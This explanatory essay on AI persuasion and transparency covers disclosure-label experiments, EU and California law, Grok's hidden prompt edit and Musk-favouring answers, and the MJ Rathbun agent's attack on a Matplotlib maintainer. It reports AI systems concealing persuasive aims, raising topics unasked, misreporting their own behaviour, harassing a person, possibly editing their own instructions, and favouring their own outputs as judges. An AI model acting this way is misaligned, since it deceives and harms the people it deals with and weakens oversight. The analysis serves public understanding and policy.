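Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. A third saw no disclosure, a third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and the rest saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

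| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone had no detectable effect, and the study was large enough to rule out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Revealing the aim and instructions cut the shift by about half. People who saw this information argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw nothing, so the smaller shift wasn't due to people leaving early.

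Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label made no difference because 98–99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without it. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the American experiment, where only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. Most readers there learned something new from the label, and it still made no difference. A simpler explanation for both results is that when a message consists of facts and reasons, people judge it on those, and it doesn't matter much who supplied them.

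If that is right, a label should matter far more when the message depends on who is speaking. "I am a black man" adds weight to an opinion about Black Lives Matter, but not when the comment is labelled as AI. Gallegos and colleagues also expect a larger penalty for messages that sound more personal and human, though neither experiment tested such messages. So the label studies don't show that disclosure would have been pointless on Reddit. With a label, the generic arguments might have won nearly as many deltas, but the comments posing as survivors and counsellors would have made no sense.

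Labels also let a group refuse to admit an AI, set rules for it or stop replying to it, and a persuasion score doesn't measure these uses. In the Korean experiment, the seniors ignored the dissenter because they knew it was an AI. Members of r/changemyview had already decided how to treat AI participants, but concealment kept them from acting on that decision.

### What the law reaches

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot might well have qualified for that exception.

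The duty to disclose that a system is an AI does not extend to its purpose, so a labelled chatbot with secret instructions to promote one supplier can satisfy Article 50(1) in full. If someone asks ChatGPT for forum comments and posts them under his own name, his readers are probably not interacting directly with an AI system in the legal sense, so the duty would not apply. Another part of Article 50 requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

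Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Distorting people's decisions can be the aim of the technique or just its effect. Most of the influence described so far would not meet the harm condition, because it's hard to argue that someone suffered significant harm by awarding a delta.

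California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. Disclosing the bot is enough to comply. The law doesn't cover political argument that isn't meant to influence an election, and it may not cover a bot in a private work channel, because it concerns public-facing sites and apps.

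The three rules would apply roughly as follows if a company did these things today in the jurisdiction each rule covers, the EU or California. Courts might read them differently.

| Conduct | Article 50(1) | Article 5(1)(a) | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI accounts with invented identities in a forum | Breach | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if they promote a sale or seek to influence an election |
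| Hidden AI teammates | Breach | Probably not | Probably not |
| A labelled chatbot that hides its aim | No breach | Only if significant harm is likely | No |
| A labelled facilitator that shifts donations by accident | No breach | Probably not | No |

The EU AI Act would have been harder to apply to the Zurich researchers than to a company. Article 50 didn't yet apply during their experiment, Switzerland is outside the EU, and the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Their clearest violation was of the forum's own rules.

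Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want regulators to require disclosure of a chatbot's aim and instructions, and point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require adverts to identify themselves as such and name their sponsor. Their experiment is good evidence that this would help people resist, at least the first few times they saw such a notice. They admit that disclosure depends on what the operator chooses to report, so they want it to be binding and open to audit. But even an honest operator can only disclose an aim it knows about. In the charity experiment, Google DeepMind could have published every instruction it gave Gemini, and the donors would have found no mention of Global Fund for Women.

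## Grok's unrequested remarks about South Africa and its praise of Elon Musk

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on X, the social network Musk also owns, can bring it into a public conversation by tagging it, and everyone who reads the thread sees its answer. On 14 May 2025, many of those answers brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, no matter what the question was. According to xAI, somebody had told Grok what to say about this, unlike the facilitators in the charity experiment, who had no instructions to favour or disfavour a charity.

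### Baseball, HBO and pirates

404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a thread that began when a baseball podcast asked about the statistics of the shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* reports that when someone asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then added a paragraph about South Africa. Another user, who wanted to check a claim about the pitcher Max Scherzer, received a reply about South Africa that didn't mention baseball.

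"White genocide" is the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the victims of an organised campaign of killing. South African courts have rejected this claim. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has accused the country's leaders of openly pushing for such a genocide.

Grok often stopped short of endorsing the claim. Madison365 reproduced one reply in which Grok, talking like a pirate, changed the subject to the claim and stayed in character. It wrote that some cry that the claim is real but courts call it a myth, so "weigh both sides, ye savvy?" Someone checking that reply line by line might find little to correct. Grok hardly advocated for the claim, but it still set the agenda by raising the subject unasked and presenting the claim as an open question even though courts had rejected it.

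The episode lasted "a few hours" according to 404 Media and "several hours" according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Many of the replies had disappeared by late that afternoon.

xAI gave its explanation the following night. In the statement, which Gizmodo quotes, the company said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that, according to xAI, the change had got around the company's normal review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

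A similar incident had occurred three months earlier, in February, when users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI. He told critics that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI had reversed the change once people pointed it out. He also wrote, "I'm glad we're keeping the prompts open" (Fortune, 2025).

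### How one line gets into every thread

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the software supplies it again. Each time someone tags Grok, the software assembles a text with the system prompt at the top and the thread and question below, and the model writes a continuation. Anyone who edits the system prompt changes the top of every later text without retraining the model or requiring users to install anything.

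Suppose an edit gives Grok a stray instruction, people tag it 2,000 times an hour, and it acts on the instruction in a quarter of its replies. With these invented figures, the instruction's topic would be in 3,000 threads after six hours. The Zurich researchers needed four months to reach about a third as many posts on Reddit.

xAI's statement described the instruction without quoting it. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by a group of forecasters, reproduces a version that came from Grok itself. It orders Grok to accept the claim as real and to reflect this in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". It also tells Grok to acknowledge the complexity of the issue, which would account for the even-handed pirate. But the essay warns that Grok may have made the wording up, and an invented instruction would naturally fit what Grok had been posting all day. The essay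 also mentions a suggestion that the command came in through a connected tool and not through the prompt.

### Instruction, training or trickery

Somebody who read only the HBO thread had at least three explanations to choose from. The operator might have told Grok to raise the subject. Grok might have picked up the habit in training. Or a user might have tricked it, for example with a post higher up the thread that the reader had missed. All three could produce the same reply, word for word, so the reply can't tell you which one is true. You need evidence that the explanations disagree about:

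| What to check | Operator's instruction | Trained tendency | User's trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do many strangers' unrelated threads show it? | Yes | Yes | Only if the trick spreads |
| Does it start and stop within hours? | Yes | Only if the company swaps the model | Yes |
| Does the same model do it in another app? | Only if that app has the instruction too | Usually | Only if someone repeats the trick |
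| Does a plain, neutral question set it off? | Yes | Yes | No |

In May, Grok brought up South Africa in threads about sport, television and US health policy. The people who started them had no apparent connection, so it is unlikely that users tricked Grok into the remarks. The remarks also began and ended within a day, which fits a prompt edit much better than a habit learned in training.

Grok's explanations of its remarks were less useful than they looked. It told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. When Mediaite asked for its article *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’*, Grok blamed a training update that had "over-weighted" the subject, and gave a good deal of technical detail. These explanations can't both be the whole story, and the first deserves more weight, because a model can copy an instruction from the text it is given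 but has no record of its own training to consult. The instruction had presumably gone by the time Mediaite published Grok's explanation.

xAI's statement settles the matter for most purposes, but the two halves of it aren't equally well supported. The pattern across threads independently suggests that somebody changed the prompt. For the claim that the change was unauthorised there is only xAI's word, and xAI had an obvious interest in saying so.

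### Grok 4 looks up its owner

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, reproduced this on his first attempt, as he describes in *Grok* (Willison, 2025). He asked the model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. According to its reasoning log, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject because his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and then answered "Israel".

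Willison didn't think another hidden instruction caused this, though it looks that way. Grok readily repeated its system prompt when he asked. The prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, but it didn't mention Musk's views. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran ordinary searches and produced a long comparison of the arguments. His best guess was that the model "knew" xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so when asked for its own opinion, it searched for Musk's.

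xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could fall in line with the company. The evidence fits a trained tendency quite well, though not a uniform one. Willison also reports a run in which Grok searched for its own past statements instead, and answered "Palestine".

Someone who saw only the word "Israel" in a thread would not have known that Musk's posts were involved. The log showed that they were, but it didn't show anyone's intention, and Willison thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. Even so, a group that asked Grok for a neutral opinion would sometimes have been getting its owner's opinion instead.

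xAI's first remedy was another line in the prompt, telling Grok to rely on its independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), a comment in an earlier version of the prompt had said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". So a sentence in the prompt was covering for a habit in the model, and an operator that dropped the sentence might have got the habit back.

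### Fitter than LeBron James

In November 2025, Grok began to rank Musk above nearly everyone. It told people on X that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, funnier than the comedian Jerry Seinfeld, and able to beat the boxer Mike Tyson with the help of gadgets. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok put him ahead of Albert Einstein for intelligence. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that Grok also rated him better at resurrection than Jesus.

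Unlike with its South Africa remarks, Grok usually didn't choose the topic when it praised Musk, because users had asked for comparisons. The praise was self-promotion because Grok picked Musk as the winner whatever the category.

Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him. This is probably partly true. Once the first answers had spread, people competed to invent sillier contests, including unflattering ones, and the funniest results spread most widely. But The Daily Beast points out that many of the questions were open-ended. Asking who is fitter is not a trick, and Grok was able to give a sensible answer. When The Verge's reporter put the LeBron James question to Grok's private chat version, it conceded that James has "a significantly better physique".

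That was only one question, but it suggests that the cause was specific to the version on X. It could have been a hidden instruction, a different version of the model, or posts the software was feeding into it. xAI had updated its published prompts three days earlier, and The Verge found nothing in them that clearly explained the praise. The update even included an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs. The cause is still unclear, and the table above is of little further use without access to the model. Someone with access could have swapped Musk's name for another rich executive's, as in the venue example.

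### What became of the promises

xAI did publish its prompts, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025 and found that only xAI and Anthropic were publishing theirs. By that measure, xAI was well ahead of OpenAI and Google.

xAI's published record of Grok's prompts had gaps. In early July, before the release of Grok 4, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later blamed instructions that included a line telling Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that the line never appeared in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he suggested that it publish them automatically whenever it deployed a new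 one.

The updates then seem to have stopped. In September 2026, the GitHub page of xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI there, gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last change to the prompts. The company had updated several of its other projects within the previous few weeks. Moore, writing for the British radio station LBC, reports that on Friday 21 November, Grok stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people. The published prompts don't show what xAI did to cause this. It may have used a filter and left the prompts unchanged for those ten months, in which case the public record was accurate but didn't show what had happened.

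Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products, so he evidently no longer counted xAI. In July 2026, xAI released all the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, hours after an outcry over the tool uploading users' files. That release does not cover the bot that talks to people on X.

Outsiders can't inspect the other two remedies, the stricter review and the monitoring team, but the November episode isn't encouraging. The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims that Elon Musk is fitter than LeBron* (2025), which credits Reuters, says that people had been reporting the rankings over the previous week. The round-the-clock monitoring team either missed the rankings or didn't see a problem with them.

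### What a published prompt can catch

Publishing system prompts works best against hasty meddling. The line added to Grok's prompt in February lasted only until users read it. Fortune (2025) reported that Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI was able to link a rightward shift in Grok's answers to a prompt change made on a Monday in July. Without a dated prompt, people would have been left comparing screenshots. If the instruction about South Africa had been public the morning it was added, the argument about what caused Grok's remarks would have been much shorter.

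AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish their prompts, and governments to consider requiring it. Companies could black out dangerous details, such as a list of bomb-making methods to avoid, if they justified each gap. A company could still publish one prompt and use another, but the essay argues that whistleblowers could expose the lie, and that investors, regulators and journalists punish an outright lie more harshly than silence. This is a fair answer to fraud, but it doesn't help when a company forgets to update a file, which is the likelier explanation for the missing line in July.

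Even a complete prompt can be hard to interpret. Grok's prompt that month told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, which many people would read as harmless. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025) that models don't precisely understand their system prompts, and that the changes seemed to have encouraged toxic output. xAI removed the line from Grok 3's prompt, but days later Willison found it in Grok 4's.

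A prompt is only part of what shapes an answer. AI Futures Project concedes that a company with a long-term plan to sway opinion could train its model to do so, which would be subtler than Grok's unrequested remarks and would get around any rule about prompts. It proposes that companies publish the document setting out the values they are training for, as OpenAI and Anthropic more or less do. That would expose a slant the company had written down, but not Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk's views if, as xAI says, nobody wanted it. Finding an objective hidden by training requires testing the model itself.

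Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own Claude website and apps, but these don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude. An employer or software supplier that puts an AI into a team's channel writes its own instructions, and no AI lab's public archive will contain them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign its safety chapter to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, so it doesn't help the people in the conversation either.

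### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The United States has approached the problem through federal procurement. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

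Under the order, vendors can satisfy the second principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. Officials must avoid demanding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) where practicable. Contracts must require a vendor to pay for shutting down a model if an agency cancels because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the violation.

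The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. Agencies must get at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad output. They can ask for more, including information on system prompts and bias tests.

Supporters can point out that the order regulates purchases, not private products, and that a buyer is entitled to know what it is buying. The order's main example of the problem is also real. Google's image generator had changed the race of historical figures, and AI Futures Project traces this to a line in the prompt that asked for a mix of genders and ethnicities and told the model not to reveal the guidelines. As in the South African case, an operator had given the model a hidden instruction, though the politics were different.

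The critics' best argument is that the order itself isn't neutral, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid and offers no example from the right. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, warned that the order would give companies a financial reason to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration. In August 2025, a coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen instead used the order's own principles to argue that the government shouldn't use Grok. By November, according to The Verge, the government had rolled Grok out widely.

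The wording could also allow much of what Grok did. A hidden order to bring up "white genocide" would breach the neutrality principle. If the vendor put the same order in a document that users could easily open, it would arguably comply, and only the truth-seeking principle could prohibit it. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinion would probably fall outside the neutrality principle altogether, because it covers judgements that developers encode intentionally. The "end user" is most naturally the person who typed the question, but in a thread or a meeting, most of the people an answer might sway are only reading it, and few of them would think to look up the prompt.

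## Agents that push their own contributions in online communities

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The person running the agent did not come forward for six days, whereas people knew to ask xAI when Grok brought up South Africa.

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. People download it about 130 million times a month. It is open source, so anyone can read the code and propose a change, known as a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it. Open-source projects invite contributions from strangers, so an agent that offers code isn't necessarily pushing itself on anyone. How it responds when a maintainer says no matters more.

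### The rejected pull request

Rathbun submitted its pull request on 10 February. According to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*, benchmarks suggested that the change made a piece of Matplotlib about 36% faster. But the maintainers had reserved the task for newcomers. In his series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than making the change would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it. He closed the request, noting that Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent and that the task was for people.

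Rathbun told the reviewers on GitHub to "judge the code, not the coder" and linked to a post of about 1,100 words on its blog. Shambaugh reports that the post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, used personal information from around the internet, and presented invented details as fact. Mossdorf adds in *WTF* that Rathbun compared its own 36% improvement with a 25% improvement by Shambaugh. That comparison means little unless you know how often each piece of code runs.

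Shambaugh replied on the pull request that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it. He said that personal attacks like Rathbun's would normally warrant a ban, but he didn't impose one. He also asked agents to stop their "unsolicited advocacy" about the project's AI policy, which the maintainers were still discussing. Besides promoting its own patch, Rathbun had tried to put the question of who may contribute on the maintainers' agenda, though they hadn't asked for its opinion.

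A day after the attack, Rathbun published an apology, but it left the first post online.

The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone. In the project's judgement, Rathbun had therefore oversold its work. Rathbun was arguably partly right to object, since Shambaugh closed the request because of who sent it, before the maintainers had settled whether the change was any good. Shambaugh answers that the task existed to teach somebody, and that this effort is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". That is a good reason to reserve a beginner's task for people, even if an agent could do it better.

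The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with Rathbun, usually where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full thread. This is one person's impression, so the true share could be quite different.

### What the operator had told it

The still-anonymous operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a computer and across the internet with little supervision. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh published, Rathbun's main job was to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator also told it to blog frequently about its work and to document its dealings on GitHub.

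By this account, the operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When Rathbun reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have written only "you should act more professional" once the complaints arrived. One sentence in the account, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", seems to be missing a "not", because the sentences around it deny any involvement.

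Rathbun's standing instructions were in a file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session. The file described Rathbun as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, and not let people or other AIs bully it. One heading was "Don't stand down." Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly for how ordinary it is, with none of the elaborate trickery that people usually need to get a model past its safety training.

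Those lines are easy to connect to the attack in hindsight. The same file also required brevity, and its "only real rule" began with an order not to be an asshole, so someone could have used it to explain a polite one-sentence reply if Rathbun had answered the rejection that way.

### Who decided to attack

Shambaugh sets out three possibilities and puts odds on them:

| Explanation | His odds | Some of his evidence |
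|---|---|---|
| Rathbun wrote and published the post without direction | 75% | It worked faster than a person could, later apologised, and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered the post or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message Rathbun throughout, and has released no private logs |
| A person was pretending to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people pose as agents elsewhere |

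He also had activity data from GitHub, which, as Shambaugh describes, show that Rathbun worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes a lone human impostor very unlikely. It helps much less in deciding between the first two explanations, since an operator could have sent one angry message in the seventh hour without changing the activity pattern. Rathbun's posts also have the usual marks of AI text, while the operator's post has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. These differences are good evidence of who composed the sentences, but not of who wanted them written.

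The apology is better evidence, because an operator who set out to cause trouble would have had little reason to order one. But the operator admits to telling Rathbun to be more professional, and that message may have prompted the apology. Odds of three to one that the operator did not direct the attack seem reasonable, though much of the case relies on the account of the operator, who is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their role.

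### Why an agent might do this undirected

If the operator is telling the truth, Rathbun might simply have been persisting with its task, since shaming a maintainer is one way to get a pull request merged. This is plausible, but Rathbun had orders to blog about its work and would probably have written about the rejection anyway, so only the hostility needs a special explanation. Rathbun also apologised a day later, which an agent intent on getting that one change merged had no obvious reason to do.

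Imitation explains the hostility better. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many public quarrels over rejected work, with accusations of gatekeeping, appeals to judge the work on its merits, and contrite follow-up posts. Imitation is also compatible with the other explanations, because a model instructed by a file not to back down must still work out how to respond, and its training data contains many examples it can follow.

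One attack followed by an apology doesn't suggest that Rathbun had an aim of its own. A steady, unexplained push in one direction would suggest that. Rathbun did keep submitting code to other projects, but it had instructions to do so.

The best argument that Rathbun had an aim of its own is that it may have written some of those instructions itself. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and a line about championing free speech appeared or changed. If Rathbun added "Don't stand down", it gave itself a goal that every later session would inherit. That might count as the agent's own aim, at least in a weak sense. The free-speech line looks more like a person's work, because "amendment" is misspelled. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator supplied several lines and Rathbun edited and added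 others.

### The records that would settle it

Dated copies of SOUL.md would show who added each line and when. The operator's timestamped messages would show whether anyone ordered the attack. An investigator would also need the exact text the model received just before it wrote the post, and the name of the model, since the operator switched between several from different companies. The operator did this so that no single company would see everything Rathbun was doing, which also means that no AI company can reconstruct the episode from its own logs.

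With those records, the investigator could replay the rejection a few hundred times, changing one thing at a time. If the attacks stopped when "Don't stand down" was removed, that line would be the cause. If they continued even with a bland file, the cause would more likely be something the model had learned in training. The investigator could also change Shambaugh's reason for closing the request from "this task is for people" to "the gain is too small". If Rathbun attacked him just as often, the complaint about prejudice would look like a convenient argument rather than the cause of the dispute.

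Rathbun's own account is much less useful. In a later comment, it wrote that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack, but it also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised people not to rely on it.

He also thinks the exact explanation doesn't matter much, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace whether or not a person orders it. That is right for the victim, but the explanation matters more to anyone trying to prevent the next attack. Holding operators liable would deter someone who orders an attack, but it would do less about a careless hobbyist who doesn't know what the agent is about to post. Preventing agents from rewriting their own instructions, or from publishing posts about named people without approval, would help more in that case.

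Rathbun may not be an isolated case, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent under test had used false identities to pressure a maintainer.

### Whose promotion is it on Moltbook?

According to its operator, Rathbun spent some time early on at Moltbook, a message board for agents. When a post there promotes something, it is hard to tell whether the idea came from an agent or a human. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook came from humans masquerading as bots. He adds that it's unclear whether these humans told agents what to post or did something more manual.

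The share could well be higher for promotional posts, because a person with something to sell has more reason to interfere. Suppose that posts directed by people are twice as likely to be promotional as the rest. The share of promotional posts that people directed would then be:

(0.54 × 2) ÷ (0.54 × 2 + 0.46) = 70%

The factor of two is invented, but any factor above one pushes the share above 54%.

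The remaining 30% wouldn't all be the agents' own idea either. An agent with standing instructions can promote its owner's business for weeks without receiving another message. Rhea's offer of podcast spots at the New York dinner would have served its owner's company even if he had sent no messages that evening.

On a site where owners can instruct their agents, a count of promotional posts can measure how much advertising readers see, but not what agents promote when people leave them alone. To find that out, researchers would have to link each account to its owner, check whether the owner gains from what the account promotes, and see the agent's instructions. Without the instructions, a sales pitch an owner ordered looks the same as one an agent picked up from other posts on the site.

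### How communities have changed their rules

In November 2025, before Rathbun arrived, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* already told people not to post AI output as comments and to make sure they understood any code that AI had helped them write. It had no rule specifically about agents. By 23 February 2026, Matplotlib had "strictly forbidden" anyone to post AI-generated content through bots or agents. The ban may be older than Rathbun's pull request, so it wasn't necessarily a response to it.

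Matplotlib's current rules go further and bar outside agents from interacting directly with the project, whether through code or comments. Contributors must disclose their use of AI in each pull request, and the maintainers close AI-generated pull requests for beginners' tasks. People can still use AI to understand the code, get ideas or translate their own comments.

Other projects have similar rules. NumPy's *AI Policy*, for Python's main library for numerical work, prohibits agents from submitting code autonomously and instructs contributors not to let AI speak for them, except for translation or grammar. silx's *Policy on generative AI*, for a smaller scientific library, follows NumPy's and forbids using AI on easy tasks, for much the same reason Shambaugh gave. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* rejects contributions from agents, partly because they are a security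 risk, but exempts the organisation's own automated workflows. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* are milder, making the person who submits a change responsible for it and encouraging disclosure without requiring it.

The main disagreement, over whether agents should be allowed to submit changes themselves, came up among the developers of NuttX, an operating system. Golin (2026) called a vote on copying Matplotlib's February policy almost word for word. Another contributor objected that AI can explain a change to reviewers, especially when its author isn't a native English speaker, and that letting an agent submit the change was a natural next step. He wanted a rule that punished only low-value contributions. Golin was happy for people to get help with their English, but refused to allow automatic submission because no person would be involved.

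The objector's rule is fairer to a good agent, but somebody has to read a contribution to find out that it is low-value, and these projects are short of reviewers' time. A ban lets a maintainer close a request in a few seconds, as Shambaugh did.

But he could do that only because Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent. If Rathbun had concealed this, he would have had to judge the code, and people in the experiments on hidden AI teammates could barely tell AIs from humans. A ban on agents is therefore easiest to enforce against those that disclose what they are, which gives operators a reason to hide their agents.

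English Wikipedia has long required operators to get approval before running a bot, and it holds them responsible for the bot's edits. A similar rule at Matplotlib would have let Shambaugh contact the agent's operator on the first day. He wants broader rules under which agents are identifiable as agents and traceable to their operators, operators are liable for what their agents do, and platforms must enforce these requirements. An operator who wanted to stay hidden could still break such rules, so their effect would depend largely on how actively platforms looked for violations.

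No project can do all of this by itself. Matplotlib's rules cover its own GitHub pages and forum, but Rathbun published the attack on its blog, where the maintainers had no control. GitHub, which hosted the blog, and Rathbun's operator could each have taken the post down.

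## Models that favour their own answers and their makers' products

MJ Rathbun promoted its own code openly, so Matplotlib's maintainers knew whose work it was defending. A model's bias towards itself is harder to see when it acts as a judge. Suppose a team asks each agent in its Slack channel to propose a plan and then vote on the proposals. If every agent favours plans written by the model it runs on, three agents that share a model will outvote two that share another, regardless of the plans' quality.

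This tendency to rate one's own output above equally good output from others is called self-preference. It also matters outside group chats, because developers use models as judges to build leaderboards and to produce the scores used to train other models (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*).

### A formula, and a misleading win rate

Suppose a judge approves or rejects answers, some of which it wrote itself. Its self-preference is the difference between two chances:

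self-preference = P(approves a good answer that is its own) − P(approves a good answer that is someone else's)

The following numbers are invented. A judge reviews 100 of its own answers and 100 from other models:

| | Its own answers | Other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers, and how many it approves | 80, approves 72 (90%) | 50, approves 45 (90%) |
| Bad answers, and how many it approves | 20, approves 4 (20%) | 50, approves 10 (20%) |
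| Overall approval rate | 76% | 55% |

The judge approves 90% of good answers, whether they are its own or other models', so its self-preference is zero. The 21-point gap in its overall approval rates arises entirely because it writes better answers. Suppose a second judge sees the same answers and approves 76 of its own 80 good ones (95%) but only 40 of the other models' 50 (80%). Its self-preference is 15 points. If it approves bad answers at the same rates as the first judge, its raw gap is 30 points, twice its self-preference.

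The formula covers only good answers, but a team may care more about bad ones. A judge could treat good answers fairly and still approve half of its own bad ones, so the same difference is worth calculating for bad answers too. Both calculations need someone other than the judge to decide which answers are good, and most of the disagreement between researchers comes from how they make that decision.

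### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model unlabelled pairs of summaries and asked which was better and, separately, which it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by the other two models and by people with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

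They found signs of self-preference without having anyone grade the summaries. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed about quality, the rates at which each chose its own summaries over the other's would add up to 100%. If each chose its own 60% of the time, the total would be 120%, so at least one must be favouring its own work. The actual totals were above 100%.

The researchers next trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on examples from 500 articles, which raised their accuracy at recognising their own summaries above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name. On the other set, and with Llama 2, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

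Familiarity could produce much of this bias even if a model doesn't recognise its own writing. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text is unusually predictable to it. A judge that favours predictable text will therefore favour its own answers, as well as equally predictable answers from other sources. This would help to explain why judges also tend to favour models from their own family, as *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes.

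The link between recognition and preference doesn't rule out familiarity as the explanation, since a model could rely on predictability for both. But familiarity can't explain the effect of swapping the labels, because the words of the summaries stayed the same. Both effects probably exist, and they would need different remedies.

### Votes that the judge would have given anyone

A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It will then sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by mistake, which looks like self-preference.

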